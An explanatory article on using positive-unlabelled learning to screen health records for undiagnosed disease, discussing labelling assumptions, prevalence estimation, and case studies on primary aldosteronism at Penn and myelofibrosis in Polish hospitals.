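# Screening for undiagnosed patients with positive-unlabelled and semi-supervised learning: assumptions, errors and clinical consequences

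## What a missing diagnosis can mean, and how models learn from it

Screening from health records means searching existing clinic and hospital records for patients who probably have an undiagnosed disease, so that a clinician can offer them a test. The search usually relies on a statistical model trained on many patients' records. Each record includes features, such as age, laboratory results, prescriptions and past visits, and a label that marks whether the patient has the disease. The model learns which features go with the label. Model builders commonly use diagnosis codes as the label. These are short standard entries, from systems such as the International Classification of Diseases, that clinicians or professional coders add to the record.

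A diagnosis code is fairly good evidence that a patient has a disease, but a missing code is much weaker evidence that the patient is free of it, because doctors record the diseases they find and seldom list the ones a patient does not have. Model builders therefore start with a group of confirmed cases and a far larger group whose disease status is unknown, which includes the undiagnosed patients they hope to find. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of the field, traces the term to the early 2000s and gives undiagnosed disease as one of its three opening examples.

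### Three meanings of an absent code

A patient with no code for a disease may not have it. The disease may also be undiagnosed, meaning the patient has it but no clinician has recognised it, or uncoded, meaning a clinician knows about it, and perhaps wrote it in the notes, but nobody entered the code.

Many diagnoses are left uncoded. Canaway, Chidgey and colleagues (2024) found in *Undercounting diagnoses in Australian general practice* that 26.4% of diagnoses of six chronic diseases in 84 practices existed only as typed text. Busy doctors skip the drop-down list. Nicholson, Tate and colleagues (2011) suggest in *What does validation of cases in electronic record databases mean?* that some doctors may also leave a stigmatising diagnosis uncoded to keep it out of summary records. Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2025) add in *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease* that a doctor can have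 a sound reason for leaving out a code, for instance when a patient is terminally ill, and that most patients with uncoded kidney disease eventually get a code.

When a record shows an abnormal test result but no follow-up, it is hard to tell whether the patient is undiagnosed or diagnosed but uncoded. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, distinguish between a laboratory value in the disease range, a clinician's awareness of the condition, and a recorded diagnosis. One abnormal value is not yet a diagnosis, and a clinician may reasonably decide that a borderline result does not need one. So an abnormal result with no code after it does not prove that a clinician missed a diagnosis.

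In screening, the benefit of flagging a patient depends on why the diagnosis is missing. A healthy patient gets a test and some worry, while an undiagnosed patient can get a diagnosis, which is the purpose of the programme. A patient who was diagnosed but never coded learns nothing new from the test. Adding the code may still help, because codes trigger prescribing alerts and check-up reminders, as Stewart and colleagues describe. But a developer who counts this patient as a new diagnosis overstates what the model has done.

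Chart review can only partly show why a diagnosis is missing. Nicholson and colleagues separate two questions that researchers often confuse, whether the doctor thought the patient had the disease and whether the doctor was right. A reviewer with the full notes can answer the first question, and so can find cases that were diagnosed but not coded. Undiagnosed cases leave less evidence in the notes, because a doctor who never considered the disease may never have ordered the test for it.

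### Disease status, label, and the measures of a screening model

Let y be a patient's disease status, with y = 1 if the patient has the disease and y = 0 if not. Let s be the label, with s = 1 if the record confirms the disease, usually by a code, and s = 0 otherwise. Let x be the features in the patient's record. Patients with s = 1 are the labelled positives, and the rest are unlabelled. PU learning assumes that every patient with s = 1 has the disease. This is only roughly true of health records, because a doctor may code a tentative diagnosis, rule it out later and leave the code in place.

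Now take 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have the disease, and a model that flags 200 patients, 30 of them ill.

- Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model leaves alone: 790 of 960, or 82%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 30 of 200, or 15%.

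The PPV of 15% is low compared with the other figures because the disease is rare. Even a modest error rate among 960 healthy people produces 170 false positives, far more than the 30 true positives.

All of these except prevalence depend on the cut-off the clinic sets for flagging a patient. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so that about 10% of the patients given a 10% probability have it.

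A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged because the patients stay in the same order, but a doctor following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk of cancer. Models trained on incomplete codes are prone to a milder version of this fault.

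### Supervised, semi-supervised and positive-unlabelled learning

In ordinary supervised learning, the training data include the true disease status, y, of every patient. Bekker and Davis give an example table of four people, with columns such as age, family history and fatigue. The 63-year-old and the 34-year-old have diabetes, the 25-year-old and the 49-year-old do not, and the model is trained on all four labels.

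Semi-supervised learning combines a small set of records where the patient's disease status is known, usually including patients with and without the disease, with many records where it is unknown. The additional records help only if their structure carries some information about the disease, for instance if patients with similar records tend to share the same status. If the small set is a representative sample, it also gives a direct estimate of the prevalence.

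PU learning is the special case in which all the known answers are "yes". In the PU version of the toy table, only the 63-year-old has a label. The 34-year-old also has diabetes but is unlabelled, like the two healthy people. The crudest approach is to treat everyone without a label as healthy and run an ordinary supervised method. Bekker and Davis call this assumption naive and obviously false, but note that people often make it because it lets them use standard software unchanged.

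### The labelling probability

What such a crude model actually estimates is p(s=1|x), the chance that a patient with record x carries a label. A screening programme wants p(y=1|x), the chance that the patient is ill. One more quantity connects the two: the labelling probability e(x) = p(s=1|y=1, x), the chance that a patient who has the disease, and whose record is x, also has the label. Then

p(s=1|x) = e(x) · p(y=1|x).

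Only patients with the disease are labelled. The probability that a patient with features x is labelled is therefore the probability that they have the disease, p(y=1|x), multiplied by the probability that they are labelled if they have it, e(x).

In a health record, the labelling probability e(x) depends on several events. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy people but store only the positive results. In that case, e(x) is the chance that a doctor tests the patient multiplied by the chance that a positive result is recorded. A low e(x) can come from missed diagnoses or from unrecorded results, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

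The simplest assumption about e(x) is that it is a constant c for every patient with the disease. This is called "selected completely at random", or SCAR. Labelled patients are then a fair sample of all patients with the disease, and p(s=1|x) is c times p(y=1|x). A model trained on codes therefore ranks patients in the right order but gives them all probabilities that are too low, and dividing its scores by c corrects them. That convenience explains much of SCAR's popularity, but the assumption is doubtful in medicine. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, which depends on the severity of the patient's symptoms and on their socio-economic status.

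"Selected at random" (SAR) is a weaker assumption than "selected completely at random" (SCAR). It lets the labelling probability vary between patients, but only with features in the record. Under SAR, unlike SCAR, a model trained on diagnosis codes can rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose Ann rarely sees a doctor. Her chance of having the disease is 30%, and if she has it, her chance of having a code is 20%, so the model predicts 6% for her. Ben visits the clinic every month. His chance of having the disease is 10%, and if he has it, his chance of having a code is 80%, so the model predicts 8%. It therefore ranks Ben above Ann, although she is three times as likely to have the disease.

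The problem is less severe when the patients who are most obviously ill are also the most likely to be labelled. According to the survey, the model then still ranks patients correctly, but its probabilities are wrong. Undiagnosed disease does not necessarily follow this pattern.

In their SAR paper, Bekker and Davis measured how much a wrong SCAR assumption harms classification, using newsgroup posts rather than patient data. They hid labels at rates that depended on three words in each post, then trained classifiers on 12 such datasets. They scored the classifiers with F1, which is high only when sensitivity and PPV are both high. The method that assumed SCAR scored between 0.56 and 0.66. Their own method, which modelled the labelling probability, scored between 0.64 and 0.80, against 0.67 to 0.89 for a classifier trained on every true label. The comparison favours their method because they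 specified which words drove the labelling, whereas a hospital would have to guess which factors affect who gets diagnosed.

In a third situation, labelling depends on things that are not in the record. Two patients with identical records may differ in how much pain they are in, how far they live from a specialist, or whether they can take a morning off work. Bekker and colleagues group everything outside SCAR and SAR as "selected not at random", but describe it more narrowly as labelling that depends on the real probability of disease even after accounting for the recorded attributes. The identity above still holds when unrecorded circumstances matter, but e(x) is then an average over them. However, diagnosed patients no longer represent undiagnosed patients with the same record, who may, for instance, have milder disease. A method that assumes labelling depends only on certain recorded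 features may also give wrong results, because other factors can affect who gets a diagnosis.

### Why records alone cannot fix the prevalence

If 20 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example have a code, perhaps 40 are ill and doctors have diagnosed and coded half of them, or perhaps 200 are ill and only a tenth have a code. The database holds 20 codes and 980 blanks in either case.

The features do not help. Both cases assume SCAR, and the model flags the same 200 patients as before, 15 of whom have a code.

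| | 40 ill, half coded | 200 ill, a tenth coded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a code | 20 | 20 |
| Ill patients without a code | 20 of 980 | 180 of 980 |
| Flagged patients with a code | 15 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 30 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82% | 94% |
| PPV | 15% | 75% |
| Ill patients among the flagged without a code | 15 of 185 | 135 of 185 |

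Sensitivity is the same in both columns because under SCAR the model catches coded and uncoded cases at the same rate, so the 15 of 20 coded cases it flagged give a fair estimate for all cases. PPV is 15% in the first column and 75% in the second. A clinic that called in the 185 flagged patients without a code would find 15 cases in the first column and 135 in the second, and nobody could tell from the records beforehand which number to expect.

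The same gap opens for a single patient. For someone without a code, the probability of disease is

p(y=1|s=0, x) = p(y=1|x) · (1 − e(x)) / (1 − p(y=1|x) · e(x)).

Suppose a model gives an unlabelled patient a 5% chance of having a diagnosis code. If half of all people with the disease have the code, the patient's risk of disease is 10% before accounting for the missing code and about 5% after. If only a tenth have it, the risk is 50% before and 47% after.

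The labelling probability and the disease probability enter the data only as a product. Weng and Engelhard (2026) explain in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that doubling one factor and halving the other therefore does not change the fit to the data. Neither does swapping the two functions, which turns a group of patients who are often ill and rarely diagnosed into one that is rarely ill and reliably diagnosed. In their simulations of 4,000 artificial patients, a method that could use every feature for both factors failed completely. The same method came close to a model trained on the true answers when they restricted the labelling factor to the features that affected it.

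One might hope that SCAR, by making e(x) a single number, would remove the problem. Liu, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give a short proof from which it follows that it does not. Write α for the hidden prevalence, the share of unlabelled patients who have the disease. (The survey by Bekker and Davis mostly uses α for the prevalence among all patients.) The records of unlabelled patients are then a mixture,

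f(x) = α · f₁(x) + (1 − α) · f₀(x),

where f₁ describes the records of the ill and f₀ those of the healthy. Pick any smaller hidden prevalence α*. Take the surplus cases, a share α − α* of the group, and call them healthy people who happen to look exactly like cases. The "healthy" group now has the distribution

f₀*(x) = [(α − α*) · f₁(x) + (1 − α) · f₀(x)] / (1 − α*),

which is a perfectly valid distribution, and mixing it with f₁ in the new proportions gives back the same f(x). In the example, going from 180 hidden cases to 20 means reclassifying 160 people. The proof never touches f₁, so it goes through even when the labelled patients are entirely typical of the ill.

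Under SCAR, the records also set an upper limit on the number of ill patients. If 30% of some group of patients have the code, then c must be at least 30%, because a fraction c of the ill patients in every group has the code, and the coded share of the whole group can't be higher than that. With 20 coded patients in total, at most about 67 of the 1,000 patients could then be ill. Without SCAR, any number of ill patients from 20 to 1,000 fits the records.

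### What breaks the tie

The pattern of codes alone cannot determine the labelling probability, c, so estimating it requires a further assumption, most commonly that some patients are certainly cases. Bekker and Davis call this local certainty. Suppose a particular biopsy result proves the disease, ten patients have that result, and five of them also have the code. Then c is one half, and under SCAR the 20 codes imply 40 ill patients. If only one of the ten had the code, the estimate would be 200. But patients with a decisive test result have usually had a doctor who suspected the disease, so they are more likely than other cases to get the code. The estimate of c is then too high and the estimated prevalence too low.

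A weaker version, irreducibility, requires only that the healthy group is not a mixture that includes the ill group's pattern. This rules out the reclassification in the proof above, so the prevalence must be the highest that fits the data. Irreducibility is also hard to verify for a disease whose early stages resemble many other conditions.

We can also calculate c using a prevalence from an earlier survey or a review of a small random sample of patients. If that prevalence is 4% and 2% of patients have a code, c is 2% divided by 4%, or one half. Under SCAR, the correction needs only c. Under SAR, c corrects only the average, because the model's builders would know how many cases lack a code but not whether those cases are patients like Ann or patients like Ben.

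Assuming that the labelling probability is constant does not determine its value, as Bekker and colleagues state, although the assumption is sometimes offered as sufficient. In the table, one half and one tenth are both constants. SCAR reduces the unknown from a whole function to one number, which can then be worked out from a known prevalence or a few certain cases. SAR requires more information than this. If labelling depends only on, say, insurance type and number of visits, one can split the patients into groups by those two features and treat each group as a SCAR problem. But each group then needs its own certain cases or known prevalence, and the number of groups grows quickly with every feature added.

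Assumptions about mathematical form can also make it possible to separate the probability of disease from the probability of being labelled. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) prove that if both probabilities follow logistic curves with different parameters, the data determine those parameters. I would not rely on this for a screening programme without an outside check, because the estimate of how many people are ill then depends on the assumed shapes of two curves that nobody has observed separately.

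Dates of diagnosis can also help when labels are missing mainly because patients have not been diagnosed yet. Weng and Engelhard show that time-to-diagnosis models amount to PU models whose labelling probability must follow from those dates. These models need follow-up long enough for the cumulative number of diagnoses to level off, so that the people still undiagnosed do not have the disease. If few doctors test for a disease, diagnoses could level off for lack of testing, while some people who have it remain undiagnosed.

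Even the correct prevalence is not enough to work out how many patients are undiagnosed. If 40 patients are ill and 20 of them have a diagnosis code, the other 20 may all be unaware of their disease, or they may all be in treatment already, with the diagnosis typed into their notes. Someone has to read the notes to find out, and test the patients whose notes don't mention the disease.

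## Primary aldosteronism at Penn Medicine: assuming diagnosed cases are typical

In primary aldosteronism, the adrenal glands make too much aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure by making the body retain salt. About 5% of people with high blood pressure have the disease, rising to as much as 20% in some subgroups, such as those who also have low potassium. Removing one adrenal gland or prescribing a targeted drug treats it effectively, but doctors miss many cases. A team at the University of Pennsylvania used PU learning to look for these missed cases in health records. *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping with Internally Assessable Performance (PhIAP)* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2019) presented the method, and Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Methods for Phenotyping with Positive-Only Electronic Health Record Data* (2020), describes it at length.

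The records came from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, and covered 6,319 patients for whom a doctor had ordered a screening test for primary aldosteronism, so somebody already suspected the disease in all of them. The labelled positives were 149 patients in a research registry who had undergone adrenal vein sampling, in which a specialist draws blood from the veins of both adrenal glands to find out whether one or both are overactive. At Penn, only patients with a definite diagnosis have this procedure. Zhang also built a second model from 196 cases, adding 47 patients who had an order for the laboratory test that goes with the procedure.

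A patient could have a firm diagnosis, with diagnosis codes in their record, and still be unlabelled because nobody had sent them for sampling. The labelling probability in this study is therefore the chance that a patient with the disease had the procedure and was included in the labelled set, which is lower than the chance of being diagnosed.

### The anchor variable

Zhang calls a label of this kind an anchor variable. Every patient who has the anchor must have the disease, so its PPV is 100%. Among patients with the disease, the chance of having the anchor must not depend on any feature that the model uses, which is the SCAR assumption. An anchor that meets both requirements may still miss most cases.

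Zhang's example of a good anchor is a pathologist's report of cancer, which is nearly always right, though some patients' reports are missing from the record. Diagnosis codes are easier to obtain but less reliable. Vauvelle, Tomlinson and colleagues used them as anchors for five diseases, including dementia and type 2 diabetes, in *Phenotyping with Positive Unlabelled Learning for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2022). Their data came from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 people.

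A clinician can check the first requirement fairly easily by reading a few dozen charts of patients with the anchor. The second is harder to check because it concerns patients who have the disease but not the anchor, and nobody knows who they are.

### Elkan and Noto's correction

If the anchor meets both requirements, a very simple correction turns a model of labels into a model of disease. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived it while looking for proteins that were missing from a specialised database. Under SCAR, the labelling probability e(x) in the identity p(s=1|x) = e(x) · p(y=1|x) is a constant, c, and dividing by it gives

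p(y=1|x) = p(s=1|x) / c.

Here p(s=1|x) is the score from a model that treats unlabelled patients as healthy. If a quarter of patients with the disease have a label (c = 0.25), a score of 0.05 means a risk of 0.20, and a score of 0.10 means a risk of 0.40.

A clinic that only wants to call in the 100 patients at highest risk can skip the correction, because dividing by a constant leaves their order unchanged. Vauvelle and colleagues set c to 1 for this reason, since their genetic analysis needed only a ranking. A clinic that wants to flag everyone whose risk is above 50% does need the correction. If c is 0.25, no patient's true probability of having a label can exceed 0.25, so an accurate model with a cut-off of 0.5 would flag nobody, and the correct cut-off is 0.125 (50% of 0.25).

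The correction gives the risk before anyone takes the missing label into account. Under SCAR, the earlier formula for an unlabelled patient's risk becomes

p(y=1|s=0, x) = [(1 − c) / c] · [p(s=1|x) / (1 − p(s=1|x))].

For the patient with a score of 0.05, this comes to 3 × 0.05/0.95, or about 16%. Elkan and Noto use this figure as a training weight, entering each unlabelled example once as a case and once as a non-case. This patient would have a weight of 0.16 as a case and 0.84 as a non-case. They then train a second model on the weighted examples. On the protein data, this model came close to one trained on the true answers, with an F1 score of 0.942 against 0.947.

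### Why held-out cases give too low a value of c

All of this requires a value for c. Elkan and Noto prefer to estimate it by holding back some of the labelled cases, training the model on everything else, and averaging the model's scores over the cases held back. They argue that a labelled patient certainly has the disease, so the patient's risk is 1 and the score, which is c times the risk, must equal c.

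The mistake is to assume that because this patient has the disease, everyone with an identical record does too. Some may not, and the model's score describes all of them together. The average therefore estimates c multiplied by the average risk, p(y=1|x), among patients with the disease. This equals c only if cases and non-cases never have similar records, an assumption that Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*.

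Take 900 patients in two groups, with c again at 0.25.

| | Strong signs | Weak signs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 800 |
| Patients with the disease | 80 | 80 |
| Labelled patients | 20 | 20 |
| True risk | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Model's score | 0.20 | 0.025 |

Half of the labelled cases score 0.20 and half score 0.025, so their average is about 0.11, less than half the true value of c. Dividing the 40 labelled patients by this average gives an estimate of about 356 ill people, instead of the true 160. Dividing 0.20 by the same average gives patients with strong signs a corrected risk of about 1.8, which is impossible for a probability.

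Elkan and Noto also describe using the highest score in the data as the estimate, since no score should exceed c. In this example it gives 0.20, which is much closer. They advise against it because it depends on a single patient, which makes it very sensitive to chance.

The averaging method did well in Elkan and Noto's own tests, where every estimate for the proteins was within 0.15% of the best value they could calculate from the true labels. But those proteins were easy to tell apart, with an AUC of 0.99, and patients seldom are. Zhang shows how much this matters, using 10,000 Penn primary care patients with high blood pressure. Zhang treated the 796 who had at least three prescriptions for potassium supplements as the cases and labelled 20% of them at random, so SCAR held by design and the true c was 0.20. The Elkan–Noto method estimated c at 0.05 and the prevalence at 32%, four times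 the true 8%, and 5% of its probabilities for unlabelled patients were above 1.

### The Penn likelihood method

Zhang's alternative estimates c and the disease model together. It assumes that the risk of disease follows a logistic curve, P(x; β), where the coefficients β say how much each feature counts. A patient with record x then has a label with probability c · P(x; β), and no label with probability 1 − c · P(x; β). Multiplying these over all patients gives the likelihood,

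L(β, c) = ∏ [c · P(xᵢ; β)]^sᵢ · [1 − c · P(xᵢ; β)]^(1−sᵢ),

and the method picks the values of β and c that make it as large as possible. Dividing the share of patients with a label by c then gives the prevalence.

The estimate of c depends on the logistic curve as well as SCAR, because SCAR alone does not determine c. The curve approaches 1 for patients with the strongest signs, so using it means assuming that these patients almost certainly have the disease. If 56% of them have a label, c must be about 0.56. If a dataset has few such patients, the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

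| | True value | Penn method | Elkan–Noto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium test: c | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Potassium test: prevalence | 8% | 9% | 32% |
| Aldosteronism, 149 cases: c | unknown | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Aldosteronism, 149 cases: prevalence | unknown | 4% | 7% |
| Aldosteronism, 196 cases: c | unknown | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Aldosteronism, 196 cases: prevalence | unknown | 5% | 8% |

With 149 registry cases, one method's c of 0.56 implies about 117 more patients with the disease among the unlabelled, and the other's c of 0.35 implies about 277.

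The Penn method's advantage in ranking patients was smaller. In the potassium test it reached an AUC of 0.85, the same as a simple model that treated unlabelled patients as healthy, while a model trained on the true labels reached 0.86. The gap was clearer at the top of the list. With the cut-off set so that half of the flagged patients were true cases, the Penn method found 44% of cases and the simple model 38%. SCAR held in this test, so in theory the simple model should have ranked patients just as well. But it fitted an ordinary logistic curve, which rises to 1, to labels whose true probability levels off at 0.20. The ranking guarantee applies to the true p(s=1|x), which a model with the wrong shape only approximates.

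### How accurate the aldosteronism model was

In cross-validation, which scores each patient with a model trained on other patients, the model trained on the registry cases had a sensitivity of 66% at a cut-off of 0.5, compared with 59% for the Elkan–Noto model and 28% for the simple model. The simple model's sensitivity was low mainly because its probabilities are too small for that cut-off. All three sensitivities were measured on labelled cases, so they apply to other patients with the disease only if SCAR holds.

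Checking the flagged patients gives an estimate of the PPV without assuming that diagnosed cases are typical. Clinicians read the charts of 185 patients who received long-term care at Penn and had a predicted risk of at least 20%. They judged that 132 had primary aldosteronism and 48 did not, and could not decide on 5. The PPV was about 75% at a cut-off of 0.2 and 78% at 0.5.

Zhang also estimated the PPV without chart review, using only the labelled and unlabelled records. At the cut-off of 0.5, this gave 83% for the registry model, reasonably close to the clinicians' figure. At 0.2 it gave 56%, far below the clinicians' 75%, though with a standard error of 13 percentage points. The clinicians reviewed charts only for patients in long-term care, which may explain part of the gap.

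A short database query would have found all but seven of these unlabelled patients with the disease, by selecting anyone with either at least two diagnosis codes for primary aldosteronism or clearly abnormal hormone results. The charts also can't show how many cases the model missed, because the diagnosis requires hormone tests that many patients never had. Zhang describes the analysis as a proof of concept.

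The model had an estimated AUC of 0.98 in this group. Zhang later built a two-stage version meant for any patient, whether or not a doctor had ordered the screening test. It first predicts whether a doctor would order the test, then uses that prediction as a feature to predict the disease. Its AUC was 0.82.

### Checking calibration without knowing who is healthy

Researchers usually check calibration by sorting patients into bands of predicted risk and counting how many in each band have the disease. They can't count the cases among unlabelled patients, so Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *Testing calibration of phenotyping models using positive-only electronic health record data*, estimate the number in two ways and compare the results.

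One estimate of the number of hidden cases in each risk band uses the labelled cases. Under SCAR, both groups are spread over the bands in the same proportions, so if 60% of labelled cases have a predicted risk above 0.9, about 60% of hidden cases should too. Multiplying that share by the total number of hidden cases gives the number in the band. The other estimate adds up the model's probabilities for the unlabelled patients in the band. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

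For the registry model, the two estimates of hidden cases agreed well. In the highest band, the estimate was 106 from the labelled cases and 99 from the model's probabilities, and the test over all ten bands gave a p-value of 0.78. Zhang also tried the test on a cruder model that used little more than age, sex, race and blood pressure. This model put the prevalence at 30%, compared with 4% for the full model on the same patients and labels. The method's prevalence estimate can evidently be badly wrong when the features are poor, but here the test rejected the model, with a p-value below 0.001.

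Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. In simulations with 30,000 patients, the test failed more than half the time to detect a model that lacked six of its nine features, and the Penn cohort was much smaller. Both estimates also depend on the labelled cases being typical, so if the undiagnosed cases are milder, the estimates can match even though both are wrong.

### Training with an assumed prevalence

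The Penn method suits a logistic model with a modest number of features. For more flexible models, such as neural networks, researchers often build the prevalence into training. Marthinus du Plessis and co-workers developed this approach, and Kiryo and colleagues made it usable with very flexible models.

Training a model means choosing the one with the smallest average error, which the literature calls its risk. Let g(x) be the model's output, and let ℓ(g(x), +1) and ℓ(g(x), −1) be the penalties for that output when the patient is ill and when the patient is healthy. If α is the hidden prevalence, the average error among unlabelled patients is

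R(g) = α · E₁[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + (1 − α) · E₀[ℓ(g(x), −1)],

where E₁ is an average over the ill and E₀ an average over the healthy. Under SCAR, the labelled patients can stand in for the ill. There is no group of confirmed healthy patients, but the unlabelled group is a mixture of ill and healthy people, so subtracting the ill leaves the healthy:

(1 − α) · E₀[ℓ(g(x), −1)] = Eᵤ[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − α · E₁[ℓ(g(x), −1)].

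Here Eᵤ is an average over all unlabelled patients. Kiryo and colleagues draw their unlabelled examples from the whole population, so they replace α with the overall share of cases, which they call the class prior.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model flagged 185 of the 980 unlabelled patients and 75% of the labelled cases. With 20 hidden cases, the subtraction gives 15 true positives, 170 false positives and 5 missed cases.

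If the model's builders wrongly believe that there are 180 hidden cases, the same calculation gives 135 true positives, 50 false positives and 45 missed cases. This greatly underestimates the false positives, so training produces a model that flags too many people. Assuming twice the true prevalence doubles every patient's estimated risk, until the estimates reach 100%. A patient with a true risk of 25% then reaches a cut-off of 50%. Assuming half the true prevalence halves the estimates, and the model misses people it should flag. This mistake is easy to make for a rare disease, because the difference between 1% and 2% looks small.

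A very flexible model causes another problem, because it can memorise the training data. Imagine that it flags all 20 labelled cases and none of the 980 unlabelled patients. The formula assumes that it has also flagged all 20 hidden cases, and subtracts them from the zero unlabelled patients whom it actually flagged. The result is minus 20 false positives, which makes a useless model look better than a perfect one. Kiryo and colleagues stop this by not letting the estimate for healthy patients fall below zero:

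R̃(g) = α · E₁[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + max{0, Eᵤ[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − α · E₁[ℓ(g(x), −1)]}.

When the second part goes negative during training, their algorithm also adjusts the model in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. Under the original formula, the error on new images stopped falling and ended up higher than that of an ordinary model trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The corrected version ended with the lowest error of the three.

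Kiryo and colleagues assume the prevalence is known, and the correction does not help if the value used is wrong. The correction also still relies on SCAR, because it treats labelled patients as representative of everyone with the disease. More recent work, such as *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), starts from the same formula and changes the penalties to suit rare classes whose hidden cases are hard to distinguish from non-cases.

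### When diagnosed cases are not typical

Suppose two patients each have a 20% risk of primary aldosteronism. One has very low potassium, which in this example goes with severe disease, and doctors diagnose half of such cases. The other has only moderately high blood pressure, and doctors diagnose a tenth of such cases. A model trained on diagnoses gives the first patient a score of 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the second a score of 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02.

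No choice of divisor corrects this, because the first patient's estimated risk is always five times the second's. Dividing by 0.5 gives risks of 0.20 and 0.04, and dividing by 0.1 gives 1.00 and 0.20.

With 1,000 patients of each kind, the effect on a screening programme looks like this:

| | Severe signs | Mild signs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Diagnosed | 100 | 20 |
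| Undiagnosed | 100 | 180 |
| Risk if undiagnosed | 100 of 900 (11%) | 180 of 980 (18%) |

Among undiagnosed people, those with mild signs are more likely to have the disease than those with severe signs, because doctors have already found half of the severe cases. The model still ranks everyone with severe signs first. If the clinic flags that whole group, it catches 100 of the 120 diagnosed cases and, assuming SCAR, would report a sensitivity of 83%. But it catches only 100 of the 280 undiagnosed cases, or 36%.

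The Penn labels probably have this fault to some degree. Zhang acknowledges that patients sent for adrenal vein sampling have more severe and more treatable disease than others, and so interprets the estimated prevalence of about 5% as the prevalence of disease eligible for the procedure. This narrower definition makes SCAR more plausible, but it means that the model is not meant to detect mild cases. Zhang also notes that the estimate is similar to published figures of about 5% in primary care and 10% in specialist clinics. Those figures cover all primary aldosteronism, including milder cases, so they only loosely support the estimate.

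Zhang partly tested SCAR by letting c differ between patients above and below the median on each of several measures of contact with the health system. The prevalence estimates hardly changed. This is some evidence that patients with more contact were not much more likely to be labelled, but it does not address whether severity affected labelling.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) describes a more general test. Under SCAR, labelled cases should have the same mix of features as all cases. The test first estimates which patients are cases by adding the highest-scoring unlabelled patients to the labelled ones until the total matches a known prevalence. It then repeatedly assigns artificial labels at random within this group and checks whether the real labels look unusual by comparison.

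The test can go wrong when it guesses which unlabelled patients are cases. In the earlier example of 900 patients, SCAR holds and half of all cases have strong signs. The procedure would add all 80 unlabelled patients with strong signs to the guessed cases before any with weak signs, giving an estimate that 63% of cases have strong signs. With enough patients, the test would then wrongly reject SCAR. Teisseyre and colleagues' proof that the test limits false alarms covers only the ideal situation in which the guessed cases are the real ones, though in their experiments it also limited them on most datasets. The test also requires the prevalence, which is usually unknown.

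Without SCAR, researchers have to estimate how the labelling probability varies or make some other assumption about it. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes most existing assumptions of that kind as too restrictive and proposes a more general one. Other researchers have found ways to estimate the hidden prevalence without SCAR.

### Myelofibrosis in ten Polish hospitals

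Methods that rely on SCAR remain in use for rare diseases. *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis* (Sycz, Dabrowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with ordinary supervised learning. Primary myelofibrosis is a rare blood cancer that scars the bone marrow, and doctors often diagnose it late because its early symptoms resemble those of other conditions.

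The researchers searched the records of ten Polish hospitals from 2013 to 2022 and found 448 possible cases. Physicians confirmed 233 of these, but only 67 had blood counts from before their diagnosis, all from three of the hospitals. The comparison group was 110,000 patients of similar age and sex whose records didn't mention the disease. The features came mostly from routine blood counts, taken in the two years before diagnosis or, for the comparison group, in a random two-year window. The researchers removed codes for blood cancers because these would have revealed which patients had the disease.

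They trained four kinds of tree-based model, each in three versions. The ordinary version treated the comparison group as healthy. A second version applied the Elkan–Noto correction, holding back 10% of the labelled cases to estimate c. Each round of training had about 60 cases, so the estimate of c depended on about six patients.

The third version used the spy method, which tries to find unlabelled patients who are almost certainly healthy:

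1. Take some of the labelled cases, here 10%, and hide them among the unlabelled patients as "spies".
2. Train a model to separate the remaining labelled cases from this mixed group.
3. See how the spies score, and set a cut-off that most of them exceed. The Polish team allowed for 20% noise, so that a few unusual spies would not drag the cut-off down.
4. Treat unlabelled patients below the cut-off as reliable negatives, and train the final model on them and the labelled cases.

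The method assumes that undiagnosed patients score like the spies. If they have milder disease, many will score below the cut-off, and the final model will be trained on them as healthy examples.

The table gives each version's sensitivity, followed by its PPV.

| Model | Ordinary | Elkan–Noto | Spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 46%, 15% | 59%, 9% | 60%, 7% |
| XGBoost | 32%, 20% | 47%, 11% | 55%, 9% |
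| CatBoost | 79%, 3% | 83%, 2% | 78%, 2% |
| Random forest | 15%, 13% | 65%, 2% | 17%, 14% |

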